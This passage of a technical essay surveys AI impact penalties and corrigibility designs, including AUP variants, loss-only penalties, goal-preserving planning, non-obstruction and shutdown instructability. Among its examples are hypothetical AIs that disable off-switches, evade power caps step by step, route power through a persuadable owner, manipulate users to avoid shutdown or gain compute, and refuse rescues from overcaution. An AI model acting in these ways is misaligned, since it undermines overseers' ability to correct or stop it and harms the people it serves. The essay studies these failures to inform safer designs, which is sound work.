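|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

The AI builds a ramp for the person who could already get about and refuses to build one for the person who could not. The same problem would arise in treating an illness, because the sickest patients usually have the lowest ability and the most to gain. The scaling is sensible for losses, since taking 0.2 from someone who has only 0.2 leaves them with nothing. Dropping it removes the bias, but the penalty for helping remains.

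It is possible to keep some of the benefit of symmetry at a lower price by charging for gains and losses at different rates. Let $d_i$ be the change in the person's attainable utility for goal i. The penalty is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda_L\max(-d_i,0)+\lambda_G\max(d_i,0)\Big]$$

If the two coefficients are equal, this is the symmetric penalty without its scale. If λ_G is zero, gains are not penalized, and if it is negative, the AI is rewarded for them. With λ_L at 0.67 and λ_G at 0.2, teaching scores 0.82 and drilling scores 0.79, so the tutor teaches. The penalty for deleting coursework is as high as before. A small penalty on gains would still discourage an AI from transforming someone's life when its task doesn't call for it. But the designer would have to choose λ_G without knowing how large the useful gains will be, and a slightly higher value would make the tutor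 drill again.

### Capping the AI's gains and protecting the person

Turner's 2022 dissertation states two aims, AI agents that have limited impact on the world and agents that do not autonomously seek power. AUP pursues both with a single measurement of the AI's abilities. A designer could instead measure the AI to limit its power and measure the person to limit the harm:

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda_A}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max\big(Q_j(s,a)-Q_j(s,\varnothing),0\big)-\frac{\lambda_P}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(V^{H}_i(s_\varnothing)-V^{H}_i(s_a),0\big)$$

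The middle term penalizes gains in the AI's ability to achieve m goals, and the last term penalizes losses in the person's ability to achieve n goals. Teaching someone to read incurs no penalty unless it also makes the AI more capable. The AI incurs a penalty as soon as it copies the storeroom key for itself or breaks the owner's only screwdriver, even though breaking the screwdriver gives it no power.

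The AI's own losses no longer incur a penalty, which answers one complaint about the original AUP. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful, and gave the example of an agent whose every action makes people slightly more likely to turn it off. Each action lowers the agent's expected ability, so the original AUP penalizes it. In the combined design, such an action incurs no penalty unless it also reduces the person's ability to achieve their goals.

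The middle term penalizes gains in power but doesn't forbid them, so a large enough task reward could still outweigh the penalty for a large gain. A strict cap would rule out any action that raises the AI's average ability by more than a fixed amount. But with the stepwise baseline, the AI could stay under a cap of 0.02 by gaining 0.01 at a time, and after fifty steps it would have gained 0.5. Measuring the total gain from the starting state would prevent this, but the AI was already on at the start, so by that measure it gains nothing by disabling its off-switch. The term for the person's losses would have to penalize disabling the switch.

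Many of the same things also make both people and machines more capable. A ramp that lets someone in a wheelchair reach the street will let a wheeled robot reach it too, and the robot would be penalized for the access it gained. The cap therefore needs an allowance for tools and access that the task requires, and someone has to decide how large that allowance is. The two measures would also need comparable units for the designer to choose λ_A and λ_P sensibly.

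The combined design has a more serious gap because it does not penalize the person's gains. An AI that is not allowed to hold a master key can give one to an owner who does whatever it suggests. The symmetric penalty on the person would discourage this. The combined design would discourage it only if the estimate of the AI's ability includes what it could get the owner to do, so the designer needs a model of how people respond to persuasion for this term as well. The same difficulty arises with Armstrong's subagent, where a second robot takes the owner's place.

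No one seems to have built the combined design either. The gridworlds in the ablation study could not test it, because their humans have no goals to pursue. A better starting point is a version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' box-making workshop in which both agents work at the same time with only one key between them. The caring coefficient would set what share of the second agent's reward the first receives.

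| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the first agent lost 1 point and the second avoided losing 90. To test the combined design, a researcher could replace the shared reward with the two penalties and let the first agent copy the key. The penalty on losses would then be needed to prevent the first agent from keeping the only key, which would reduce what the second agent could do, and the penalty on gains to prevent it from making a copy, which would only increase what it could do itself.

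## Penalties on losses only

A designer who doesn't want to discourage help can leave gains out of the penalty. The AI then loses reward for making someone less able to achieve a goal, but neither loses nor gains reward for making them more able. Published work that measures other agents' abilities includes this *one-sided penalty* but not the symmetric one. The Toronto researchers who ran the kitchen experiments have two versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for planning.

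### The lower of two values

The reinforcement-learning version changes only the end of the kitchen formula. On its last step, the AI earns

$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

For each value function V that the next person might have, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues credit the AI with the lower of V(s₀) and V(s′), where s₀ is the situation when the AI began and s′ is the situation it leaves behind.

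Suppose a cook needs ten steps to bake cookies and loses 1 point per step, so V(s₀) is −10. If the AI preheats the oven and saves the cook two steps, V(s′) rises to −8, but the AI's credit is the lower of the two values, which is still −10. If the AI leaves the flour on a high shelf and adds a step, the credit falls to −11. The AI spent a step on preheating under the original kitchen formula, but it would not under this one, because it would lose a point for the step and gain no credit.

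The formula looks like a reward but works as a penalty, because

$$\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)=V(s_0)-\max\big(V(s_0)-V(s'),\,0\big)$$

The AI can't change V(s₀), so the shortfall on the right is the only part it can influence.

The formula takes the lower value for each V separately, then averages the results. How much this protects people depends on what each V covers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow a V to describe one person or to combine the values of several people. In a combined V, one person's gain can cancel another's loss before the formula takes the lower value.

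### The doll and the six entrances

The doll experiment compares the loss-only rule with two rules that reward gains, using six agents and six entrances. Each agent loses 1 point per step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the first agent a weight of 1 on its own reward and 10 on the auxiliary reward. The first agent moved the doll towards the majority when rewarded for the average value, and moved it to suit whoever had furthest to go when rewarded for the lowest value. Under the loss-only rule, it left the doll in place, which protected the sixth agent.

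For example, suppose four people have entrances at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres along a corridor, and the doll starts at 4 metres.

| Where the doll ends up | Distance for each person | Average distance | Longest distance | Average added distance, ignoring savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 metres (unmoved) | 4, 3, 2, 6 | 3.75 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 metres | 2, 1, 0, 8 | 2.75 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 5 metres | 5, 4, 3, 5 | 4.25 | 5 | 0.75 |

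People's average distance from the doll is smallest when it is at 2 metres, and their maximum distance is smallest when it is at 5 metres. A rule that counts only losses leaves the doll at 4 metres, because there are people on both sides of it and any move takes it further from someone.

This is good for the person at the far end, who would otherwise walk two extra metres for the convenience of the other three. But the doll wasn't put at 4 metres for fairness. If it had started at 9 metres, the rule would have protected the far person's one-metre walk while the others walked 9, 8 and 7 metres. A loss-only rule protects whatever people have at the start, including advantages they got by accident.

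Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving larger caring coefficients to people with lower expected returns, following a measure of social welfare called the generalized Gini function. If this were applied to losses, the penalty would be largest for taking something from the person who has least. The agent still wouldn't be rewarded for moving the doll towards that person, because gains earn no reward, whatever the coefficient.

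The rule still allows some losses to other agents. With a weight of 10 spread over six equally likely agents, it deducts about 1.67 points for each step added to one agent's journey. The first agent would therefore leave the doll one step further from the sixth if doing so saved itself two steps.

### What happens when gains earn reward

The box-making workshop, called Craft-World, shows the trouble with rewarding gains. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. It loses a point for each step it takes. The first agent can also carry extra wood to the factory for the second, but loses another 12 points by doing so. In the 2021 preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, raising the weight on the second agent's value from 0 to 7 in increments of 0.01.

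With a small penalty weight, the first agent returned the key with little effort. With large weights, it left the key near the door where the second agent would come in, and carried the extra materials. The second agent could have fetched these itself with the same effort or less, so the average reward of the two agents fell.

Because there is no discounting, the first agent will give up c points to save the second b points whenever α₂ × b is greater than c. At a weight of 1, it maximizes the sum of the two rewards. Above 1, it can give up more points than it saves the second agent. Ignoring the extra walking, if the extra wood saved the second agent 6 steps, the first would deliver it at any weight above 2, and the pair would end up 6 points worse off.

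With the loss-only formula, a designer can raise the weight without encouraging this kind of help. Returning the key still counts because it prevents a loss, but a delivery that leaves the second agent better off than at the start brings no extra reward. A high weight can still make an AI do a lot of work to prevent a small loss. At a weight of 10, it would walk nine steps to spare somebody one step of added inconvenience.

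The delivery can still reduce the first agent's penalty if it makes up for some other harm, because a single value function covers everything the second agent needs for its box. If the first agent leaves the key in an inconvenient place and adds four steps to the second agent's task, it can cancel the loss by leaving a hammer where it saves four steps. That may be a fair trade for someone who only wants a box, but not for someone who needed the key for something else.

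### Help that nobody loses by withholding

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a loss-only penalty in a gridworld where helping someone requires breaking something. They based the gridworld on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Their agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, and in some levels a person is trapped inside one.

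The penalty is a version of AUP that ignores gains. It measures how much an action lowers the agent's own Q-values compared with doing nothing for one step, averaged over randomly generated reward functions. The researchers then added a second term that used the same Q-functions to estimate how an action changed the trapped person's situation, counting both gains and losses. The agent had experience of being trapped, because walking into a vat during training trapped it until the episode ended.

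The table gives the average number of people rescued per episode over the last 100 training episodes, with one trapped person in each level.

| Position of the vat | Task reward only | With the loss-only penalty | With the penalty and the term for the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest route | 0.987 | 0.003 | 0.998 |
| Off the shortest route | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 |

In the first level, the agent without a penalty rescued people by accident when it smashed the vat in its way. Adding the penalty stopped the agent from smashing the vat, which also stopped the rescues. This failure comes from measuring the AI's abilities. Smashing the vat takes nothing from the person inside, so a penalty on that person's losses would not have prevented the rescue.

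The second level is a problem for any penalty on losses, no matter whose abilities it measures. The person was trapped before the agent arrived and stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so walking past causes no loss to penalize, while a detour to help loses points. Tong and colleagues describe agents that only avoid negative effects as overly conservative. A designer could answer that the penalty exists to limit damage and that rescues belong in the task, but would then have to think of the rescue in advance, or else reward gains generally and accept the overspending seen in Craft-World.

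### Goals that become unreachable

The planning version counts lost goals instead of lost value. In classical planning, a program starts with facts about the world, each true or false, and actions with known effects, then searches for a sequence of actions that makes its goal true. Klassen and colleagues consider a second phase, in which another agent may act after the plan ends.

A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached a goal before the plan and cannot reach it afterwards. The agent must be able to reach it with its own actions, so a goal that only the robot could achieve on someone's behalf does not count as preserved. A plan's score adds up the weights of the lost goals:

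$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\cdot\big[\,\text{agent } i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ after } \pi\,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. H is a list of goals paired with the agents who might pursue them, and every goal on it is reachable at the start. Making a new goal reachable therefore can't improve the score. The weights can represent how likely someone is to pursue each goal or how much it matters that they could.

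Klassen and colleagues illustrate the score with a robot truck that leaks oil. The truck has to reach a factory, and animals can't enter any cell it has touched. A beaver may want to get to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, its oil blocks all three goals, and the score is 3 if each goal has a weight of 1. The truck can also clean up to three cells. If it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. Only the wood stays out of reach, so the score falls to 1.

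The raccoon has to change its planned route, but the score doesn't include this effect. For such cases the researchers define a *policy side effect*, which occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal stops working. By this measure the cleaning plan scores 2, one for the wood and one for the raccoon's blocked route.

Measuring policy side effects also detects the changed door code, which a model of perfect play misses. Someone who knows the new code can still open the storeroom, so there is no goal side effect. But the owner's actual policy is to type the old code, which no longer opens the door. The designer has to know what the owner would do, but not how the owner would recover if that failed.

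### The planning experiments

Klassen and colleagues find a plan with the lowest score by turning the problem into one that an ordinary planner can solve. The planner first reaches the robot's goal and stores a copy of the resulting situation. For each goal on the list, it then tries to reach that goal from the copy using only the other agent's actions. It either reaches the goal, which adds nothing to the score, or skips it, which adds the goal's weight. It then returns to the copy before trying the next goal. The overall plan with the lowest score begins with the robot's actions that cause the least loss.

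The researchers compared this with ordinary planning and with a search for the plan that changes the fewest facts beyond those the task requires. Besides the truck, they used three settings from planning competitions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes the agents as aircraft carrying passengers in *zenotravel*, robots painting floor tiles in *floortile*, and hoists moving crates in *storage*. The table gives the number of goals lost and the planning time for five of the twelve problems.

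| Problem | Goals on the list | Ordinary planning | Fewest physical changes | Fewest goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking truck | 3 | 3 lost, 0.5 s | 3 lost, 20.2 s | 1 lost, 38.0 s |
| zeno-a | 2 | 0 lost, 0.5 s | 0 lost, 10.6 s | 0 lost, 23.3 s |
| floortile-a | 2 | 0 lost, 0.5 s | 1 lost, 16.9 s | 0 lost, 56.4 s |
| floortile-c | 4 | 1 lost, 0.5 s | 0 lost, 18.5 s | 0 lost, 97.2 s |
| storage-c | 4 | 2 lost, 0.4 s | 0 lost, 7.0 s | 0 lost, 16.2 s |

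Making fewer changes did not help. For the truck, searching for fewer changes cut the number from 17 to 13 but still left the animals with nothing. In floortile-a, it cut the number from 6 to 2 but made unreachable a goal that ordinary planning had left reachable. This may happen because robots can't stand on painted tiles. A robot that returns to its starting tile undoes one physical change, but it may then block the only gap between painted tiles that another robot could use.

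Work on limiting physical change has continued. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) also counts the facts that differ between the start and end of a task, and gives this disruption an adjustable weight when comparing plans. The truck and floortile-a examples are reasons not to use such a count to measure what other people can still do.

Counting goals directly protected them better. Ordinary planning lost goals in five of the twelve problems, while the goal-preserving search lost a goal only in the truck problem, where the truck couldn't clean enough cells. The goal-preserving search was slower because it also has to plan for everyone else. It took between 14 and 97 seconds, while ordinary planning never took more than half a second. Part of this difference may come from the software, since the goal-preserving search needed a different planner from the others.

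Irrelevant objects slowed planning further. When the researchers added two spare copies of every object in storage-c, planning time rose from 16.2 to 53.7 seconds, and the time to set up the problem rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds. A real house is full of objects that don't matter to the task. The researchers thought a better way of setting up the problem might help.

A plan can also score zero when the goals can't all be achieved together, because the planner tests each goal separately from the same copy of the world. Suppose a robot cook leaves two eggs in a kitchen shared by three housemates, who each need two for an omelette. Any one of them could make an omelette, so the score is zero, but only one of them will eat. Klassen and colleagues call their method somewhat myopic because it ignores sequences of goals. They also warn that a robot preserving the goals on its list might disrupt the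 environment further and prevent goals that nobody listed.

### Four ways to clear a garage

The choice between these rules can decide which plan an AI follows, even when all the estimates of ability are correct. In a made-up example, a household robot has to clear floor space in a garage. The owner has three goals there: repairing a bicycle, painting a chair and getting the car out. Their attainable utilities start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

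Plan A stacks some boxes and changes none of these. Plan B also hangs the tools on the wall, which makes the bicycle easier to repair. Plan C throws the tools away. Plan D hangs up the tools and throws out most of the paint, which clears the most space.

The robot's score is its task reward minus 5 times a measure of change. The symmetric rule averages the sizes of the changes in the three abilities. The goal-by-goal rule does the same but counts gains as zero. The third rule averages the three abilities first and penalizes any drop in that average.

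| Plan | Abilities afterwards | Task reward | Symmetric | Losses goal by goal | Loss of average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The symmetric rule picks A, the goal-by-goal rule picks B, and the rule on average ability picks D. B looks like the plan most owners would choose, because it clears more space than A and takes nothing away. The symmetric rule can't select B at any weight. Below a weight of 3 the robot follows D, and above 3 it follows A, so a weight low enough to permit B's harmless improvement also permits throwing out the paint.

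### Averaging and losses

Plan D gets past the rule on average ability because the bicycle's gain of 0.3 cancels the chair's loss of 0.3. The average is 0.5 before and after, so the penalty is zero. Writing dᵢ for the change in goal i, the two loss rules are related by

$$\max\Big(-\frac1n\sum_i d_i,\;0\Big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\max(-d_i,\,0)$$

The left side averages before removing the gains, and the right side removes the gains first. The two sides are equal unless some goals gain and others lose, in which case the left side gives the smaller penalty.

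The same thing happens between people. If the bicycle belongs to one housemate and the chair to another, a rule on their average ability lets the robot offset one person's loss with the other's gain. The second term that Tong and colleagues used has this weakness because it averages gains and losses together, while their penalty term removes the gains first. An average isn't always wrong, since someone who cares equally about bicycles and chairs and only wants plenty to do in the garage may be content with D. But the designer includes auxiliary goals because they don't know which one the owner will turn out to have, and a better-organized set of bicycle tools doesn't help an owner who wanted to paint the chair.

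Even the goal-by-goal rule dilutes losses, because it divides by the number of goals. If the designer adds 97 goals to make the measure more thorough, and none of the plans affect those goals, the average loss under plan D drops from 0.1 to 0.003. The robot then goes back to throwing out the paint unless the weight exceeds 133. The formula by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues has the same problem, since its probabilities add up to 1 however many value functions there are.

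A sum, such as the score that Klassen and colleagues use with equal weights, doesn't shrink as the list grows, but it counts one loss many times if the list contains twenty versions of painting a chair. A designer could solve both problems by penalizing only the largest loss, but the robot would then have no reason to avoid a second loss as large as the first.

### When the task reward is large enough

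With a weight of 1 instead of 5, the goal-by-goal rule also picks D, which scores 1.5 against 1.2 for B. The estimates of the owner's abilities are the same as before, but the penalty for throwing out the paint is now smaller than the reward for the extra space.

The weight has to be above 4 to prevent this, but only because D's task reward is 1.6. If that reward were 2.6, the weight would have to be above 14. A designer sets the weight before knowing which plans the AI will find, and a more capable AI will find more plans with large rewards.

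A very large weight brings back the paralysis that one-sided penalties were meant to avoid. At a weight of 1,000, if hanging up the tools lowered the chance of getting the car out by 0.001, plan B would score 0.87 and the robot would choose plan A instead. Almost every useful action has some tiny effect of this kind, and errors in the estimates would add more.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but adjusts the weight while the system runs, so the designer does not have to guess it, and provides formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also replaces the Q-values with any scoring function, which in principle could be an estimate of a person's ability. A limit on how often violations occur is still weaker than a limit on how much anyone loses, because a single rare violation could cause a large loss.

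In Klassen and colleagues' version of the planning method, by contrast, only lost goals add to the penalty. The robot's own moves add nothing, so no amount of saved effort can justify cutting off a goal. But the task always takes priority. The truck must reach the factory, and it would drive there even if every route cut off all three of the animals' goals.

In the garage example, a rule that forbids any plan that leaves a goal below its starting level excludes C and D before the robot compares rewards. The robot then chooses B whatever the weight, and would still choose it if D earned a hundred times as much.

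## Floors that forbid any loss

A *floor* is a constraint that keeps a person's ability from falling below a stated level, whatever the task reward. Turner gave the idea a general form in 2020 with non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if, for every goal P in S,

$$V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})\;\ge\;V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})$$

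The left side is the person's attainable utility for P if they switch the AI on, and the right side is the same quantity if they leave it off. As before, pol(P) is what the person would do to pursue P. Turner allows a small shortfall, ε, so that trivial losses don't count, and notes that the condition should keep holding while the AI runs, not just when it starts.

The condition also rules out any loss of average ability. Give each goal a weight $w_P$, with the weights adding up to 1. The change in the person's average ability is then

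$$\sum_{P\in S} w_P\Big[V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})-V_P^{\,\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}\mid\pi_{\text{AI}})\Big]$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the average can't fall whatever the weights are. With slack, it can fall by at most ε. Conversely, if the average doesn't fall under any weighting, there is no loss on any goal, because a weighting can put everything on a single goal. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how much the bicycle matters compared with the chair.

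### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrates the condition with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they can choose only donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, the AI picks pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the game ends.

The table gives the person's attainable utility if getting what they want is worth 1. The last two rows add options that are not in Turner's game.

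| | Wants pancakes | Wants donuts | Wants dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, person chooses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AI picks pancakes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI picks donuts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI picks dogs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI tosses a coin between donuts and dogs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI lets the person choose from all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every fixed choice by the AI puts at least one goal below its value in the top row. Picking donuts obstructs someone who wants dogs, and picking pancakes obstructs anyone who wants either of the other two. The coin toss obstructs both. The AI can't fit its choice to a goal it doesn't know, so it can meet the floor for all three goals only by leaving the outcome to the person.

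An AI doesn't have to take orders to meet a floor that forbids any loss in a person's ability to achieve the goals they might have. In one of Turner's examples, the AI gives the person a lot of money and shuts itself off, which can help them pursue a goal or its opposite. In another, it hides, replaces the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI. An AI that rules according to the values people had when they built it would violate the floor, because it would obstruct most other goals they might turn out to have.

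### When no plan passes

A floor gets harder to meet as the goal set S grows. If an AI paints a white wall blue and the paint won't come off, the ability of someone who wanted a white wall to have one drops from 1 to 0. Every irreversible act defeats the goal of keeping things as they were, so if S contains every conceivable goal, no useful plan meets the floor. The designer then has to specify separately what the AI should do, whereas a penalty would still rank the plans and select the least harmful.

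The AI can avoid some losses by asking first. If it opens the paint only after the owner orders a blue wall, an owner who wants a white one won't order it, so their attainable utility stays at 1. The floor therefore permits an irreversible act that depends on the person's own decision. But the AI also wears out a brush and scuffs the floorboards, and it can't ask about everything.

A designer can shorten the list instead, but then the floor doesn't protect anything left off it. For example, a floor on the garage robot's three goals would let the robot throw away the ladder.

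The other remedy is to allow a small loss, which Turner suggested after discussing the condition with a critic on an online forum. The critic proposed that the person should keep at least 98 per cent of their attainable utility for every goal. This would permit the scuffed floorboards, but the total loss it allows depends on what the AI compares each action with. If the AI uses the situation just before each action, fifty actions that each use the full allowance leave the person with 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, of their original attainable utility. If it always uses the off state, the total loss stays within 2 per cent.

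Comparing each AI with its off state doesn't prevent the same erosion across many AIs. Turner imagines people switching on a series of systems that maximize clicks on advertisements, with each system making most goals slightly harder to achieve. Every new system is compared with a world that already contains the earlier ones, so fifty systems with 2 per cent of slack each could also bring people down to 36 per cent of where they started. Turner proposes comparing each system with the world before any of them existed, such as the world of the early 21st century.

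Errors in the estimates make a long list of goals even harder to satisfy. Suppose a plan harms nobody, but each estimate has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly showing a loss, and a single such error blocks the plan. If the errors are independent, the plan passes about 90 per cent of the time with ten goals, but only about once in 23,000 tries with a thousand.

### A description and a rule

Turner offers non-obstruction as a description of an AI's actual effects, so an AI can meet the condition without a correct model of the person, or any model at all. He compared using it as an alignment method to using Kepler's laws as a method of getting to the moon.

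An AI that followed the condition as a rule would have to rely on its own estimates. If its estimate of each attainable utility can be wrong by up to 0.05, a plan that appears to leave a goal exactly at its floor could lower that goal's attainable utility by 0.1. The designer could require an estimated gain of 0.1 on every goal, but that would also exclude plans that leave the person alone. The margin can be smaller if the same error affects both the on and off estimates, since it then cancels.

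The critic's main objection applies even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose someone doesn't yet know whether they want P or Q and would pursue either in the same way, which works fully for Q but only 40 per cent as well for P. The AI knows another approach that works 99 per cent as well for Q and far better for P. A rule with no slack forbids the AI from mentioning it if the person would then adopt it, because they would do 1 per cent worse if they wanted Q. The 98 per cent rule permits this trade, but it would forbid one that made them do 5 per cent worse at Q, however much better they would do at P.

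More generally, the critic disliked a rule that accepts a plan that adds 1 to one goal and nothing to the rest, but rejects one that subtracts 1 from that goal and adds 10 to each of the others. Turner agreed that a floor only requires an AI to beat a baseline and that there are better aims, such as making people more able in general. The floor treats the existing distribution of abilities as something to protect, as the loss-only rule did with the doll.

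They disagreed about how uneven that distribution is. The critic expected people without the AI to make large mistakes, such as building a different powerful system that accidentally optimizes for some narrow goal, jokingly illustrated as a paradise of 1980s hairstyles. People's attainable utility for that goal would then be enormous with the AI off, and the floor would require the AI to match it at the expense of everything else they might want. Turner thought that people who seriously pursued each goal would usually find reasonable ways to do so. The critic replied that people can do their best and still fail catastrophically, so the dispute depends on how good people are at pursuing their goals.

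The critic also noticed that an AI under this floor has a reason to withhold information that might change someone's mind. One possible fix is to use as the baseline what people could do if the AI were off and they knew everything it knew. The critic later doubted this too, because it assumes people have knowledge they don't have, just as a model of perfect play assumes they know the changed door code.

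Another commenter wanted more than a guarantee of being no worse off. They argued that if an AI is slow enough for people to keep correcting it, people can steer it towards making their lives better. Turner thought this might be true, depending on how intelligent the people are and on other conditions that someone would have to work out. He sees the ability to correct an AI mainly as a way to get non-obstruction. This can fail if the AI acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

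### Shutdown and non-obstruction

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out when the ability to switch an AI off is enough to prevent obstruction. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window.

In their model, the AI makes a decision, the person either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI makes a second decision. The AI then shuts down, along with any subagents, or carries on, and the person gets utility $U$. $U_{\text{off}}$ is the utility the person would get if the AI shut down at the second decision whether or not they had asked it to.

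Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

- *Obedience* means that the AI is certain to shut down if the person requests it, even in situations where they normally wouldn't.
- *Vigilance* means that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to do better with the AI off. They may also request it when they don't need to.
- *Caution* means that the expected value of $U_{\text{off}}$ is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level of utility.

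An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and its behaviour ensures that the person is vigilant. Such an AI leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks it to stop and it does, so they get $U_{\text{off}}$. In all other cases, carrying on is expected to be at least as good as stopping. Therefore

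$$\mathbb{E}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}}]\;\ge\;0$$

The first inequality requires only obedience and vigilance, and it already sets a floor with shutdown as the baseline. To turn it into a version of non-obstruction, Carey and Everitt consider changes that replace both the person's utility function and their behavior, much as Turner's condition pairs a goal P with pol(P). The AI is non-obstructive for a list of changes if the first inequality still holds after each of them.

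The central theorem covers every change that *preserves vigilance*, meaning that the person remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. An AI is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This partly confirms Michael Dennis's suggestion that being correctable might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

One direction follows from the argument above, and the other depends on how many kinds of people the list includes. Suppose an AI is worth 1 to its user while it runs and 0 if it shuts down, but it ignores a shutdown request that comes up one time in 1,000. This looks harmless for most users. For someone who would count being ignored as a loss of 2,000, the expected utility is 0.999 − 2, or about −1, which is worse than shutdown. Since the list includes people who mind disobedience arbitrarily strongly, any rate of disobedience above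 zero makes the AI worse than shutdown for someone on it.

This also explains why Turner could describe a non-obstructive AI that hides and takes no orders. His goals were things people might want from the world, and an AI in hiding doesn't make those harder to get. But Carey and Everitt's list includes people who simply want the AI to obey them, and an AI that takes no orders would fail them.

An AI needs to obey a person even if it knows what they want. A chatbot could manipulate the user into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite, so that it shuts down exactly when the user would be better off without it. Carey and Everitt call such an AI *shutdown aligned*. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour is worth −1 to them and shutdown is worth 0, so the chatbot is obstructive.

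### What the shutdown theorem leaves out

Carey and Everitt's baseline is shutdown after the AI has made its first decision, which is later than Turner's baseline. Suppose an AI rewires a house so that the heating fails without it. The owner's utility is −5 with the AI running and −10 with it shut down, but would have been 0 if nobody had ever switched it on. The AI is non-obstructive in Carey and Everitt's sense because the owner is better off with it running than shut down, but Turner's condition would rule it out. Caution also rules out such cases, because it requires shutdown to have a utility of at least zero.

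The theorem also requires the person to be vigilant with probability 1, which is a heavy burden. It does not cover changes that make them less attentive, such as coming to trust the AI and no longer checking on it. And it covers only a single request to shut down, not the many smaller corrections people might want to make.

Some manipulation remains possible even if all three conditions hold. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person has no reason to request shutdown, because they are better off overall with the AI running. If the manipulation made one of the person's goals harder to achieve, a goal-by-goal floor could forbid it, because the cure wouldn't offset that loss.

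To build such an AI, Carey and Everitt propose choosing the policy with the highest task reward among those that meet all three conditions. This works if at least one policy meets them, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. A designer who had that function could tell the AI to maximize it and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as using AUP to encourage caution and having AI advisers debate a plan so that people understand it. Obedience doesn't depend on the person's values, but someone has to define shutdown, because simply cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

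### Ranking safety above the task

A designer can also use weights to stop task reward from outweighing safety, provided the task reward has an upper limit. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from January 2026, Nayebi adds up five weighted scores. From the largest weight to the smallest, they reward the AI for waiting for human approval, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task.

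The gaps between the weights make the ranking *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones match. Say the task score always lies between −B and B, so two options can differ by at most 2B. If c is the smallest impact the designer wants to rule out, the weights on impact and on the task must satisfy

$$\alpha_{\text{impact}} > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_{\text{task}}$$

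If the limit on task reward, B, is 1 and c is 0.01, the impact weight must be more than 200 times the task weight. The garage robot's penalty failed when a plan had an unexpectedly large reward, which this limit rules out. The AI may still trade an impact smaller than c for task reward. Nayebi also suggests a version that ignores impact up to a chosen threshold.

The impact score is a symmetric form of AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline. It averages the changes in several auxiliary measures, using the AI's beliefs about anything it can't see. Nayebi's examples include whether the person, or anything else in the environment, could shut the AI down within a set number of steps, and whether the AI's values have stayed the same. The score therefore protects the person's ability to stop the AI, but not an ability such as repairing a bicycle.

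Nayebi's proofs don't require a particular set of auxiliary measures, so a designer could add the person's attainable utility for other goals. But gains would then count as impact too, which would be much worse under the ranking than under an ordinary symmetric penalty, because a tutor could no longer earn enough reward to justify teaching a student to read. To create a floor, the designer would have to count only losses and keep the average from diluting them. If losses were averaged over 100 goals, with B at 1, ruling out a loss of 0.1 on one goal would take an impact weight more than 2,000 times the task weight.

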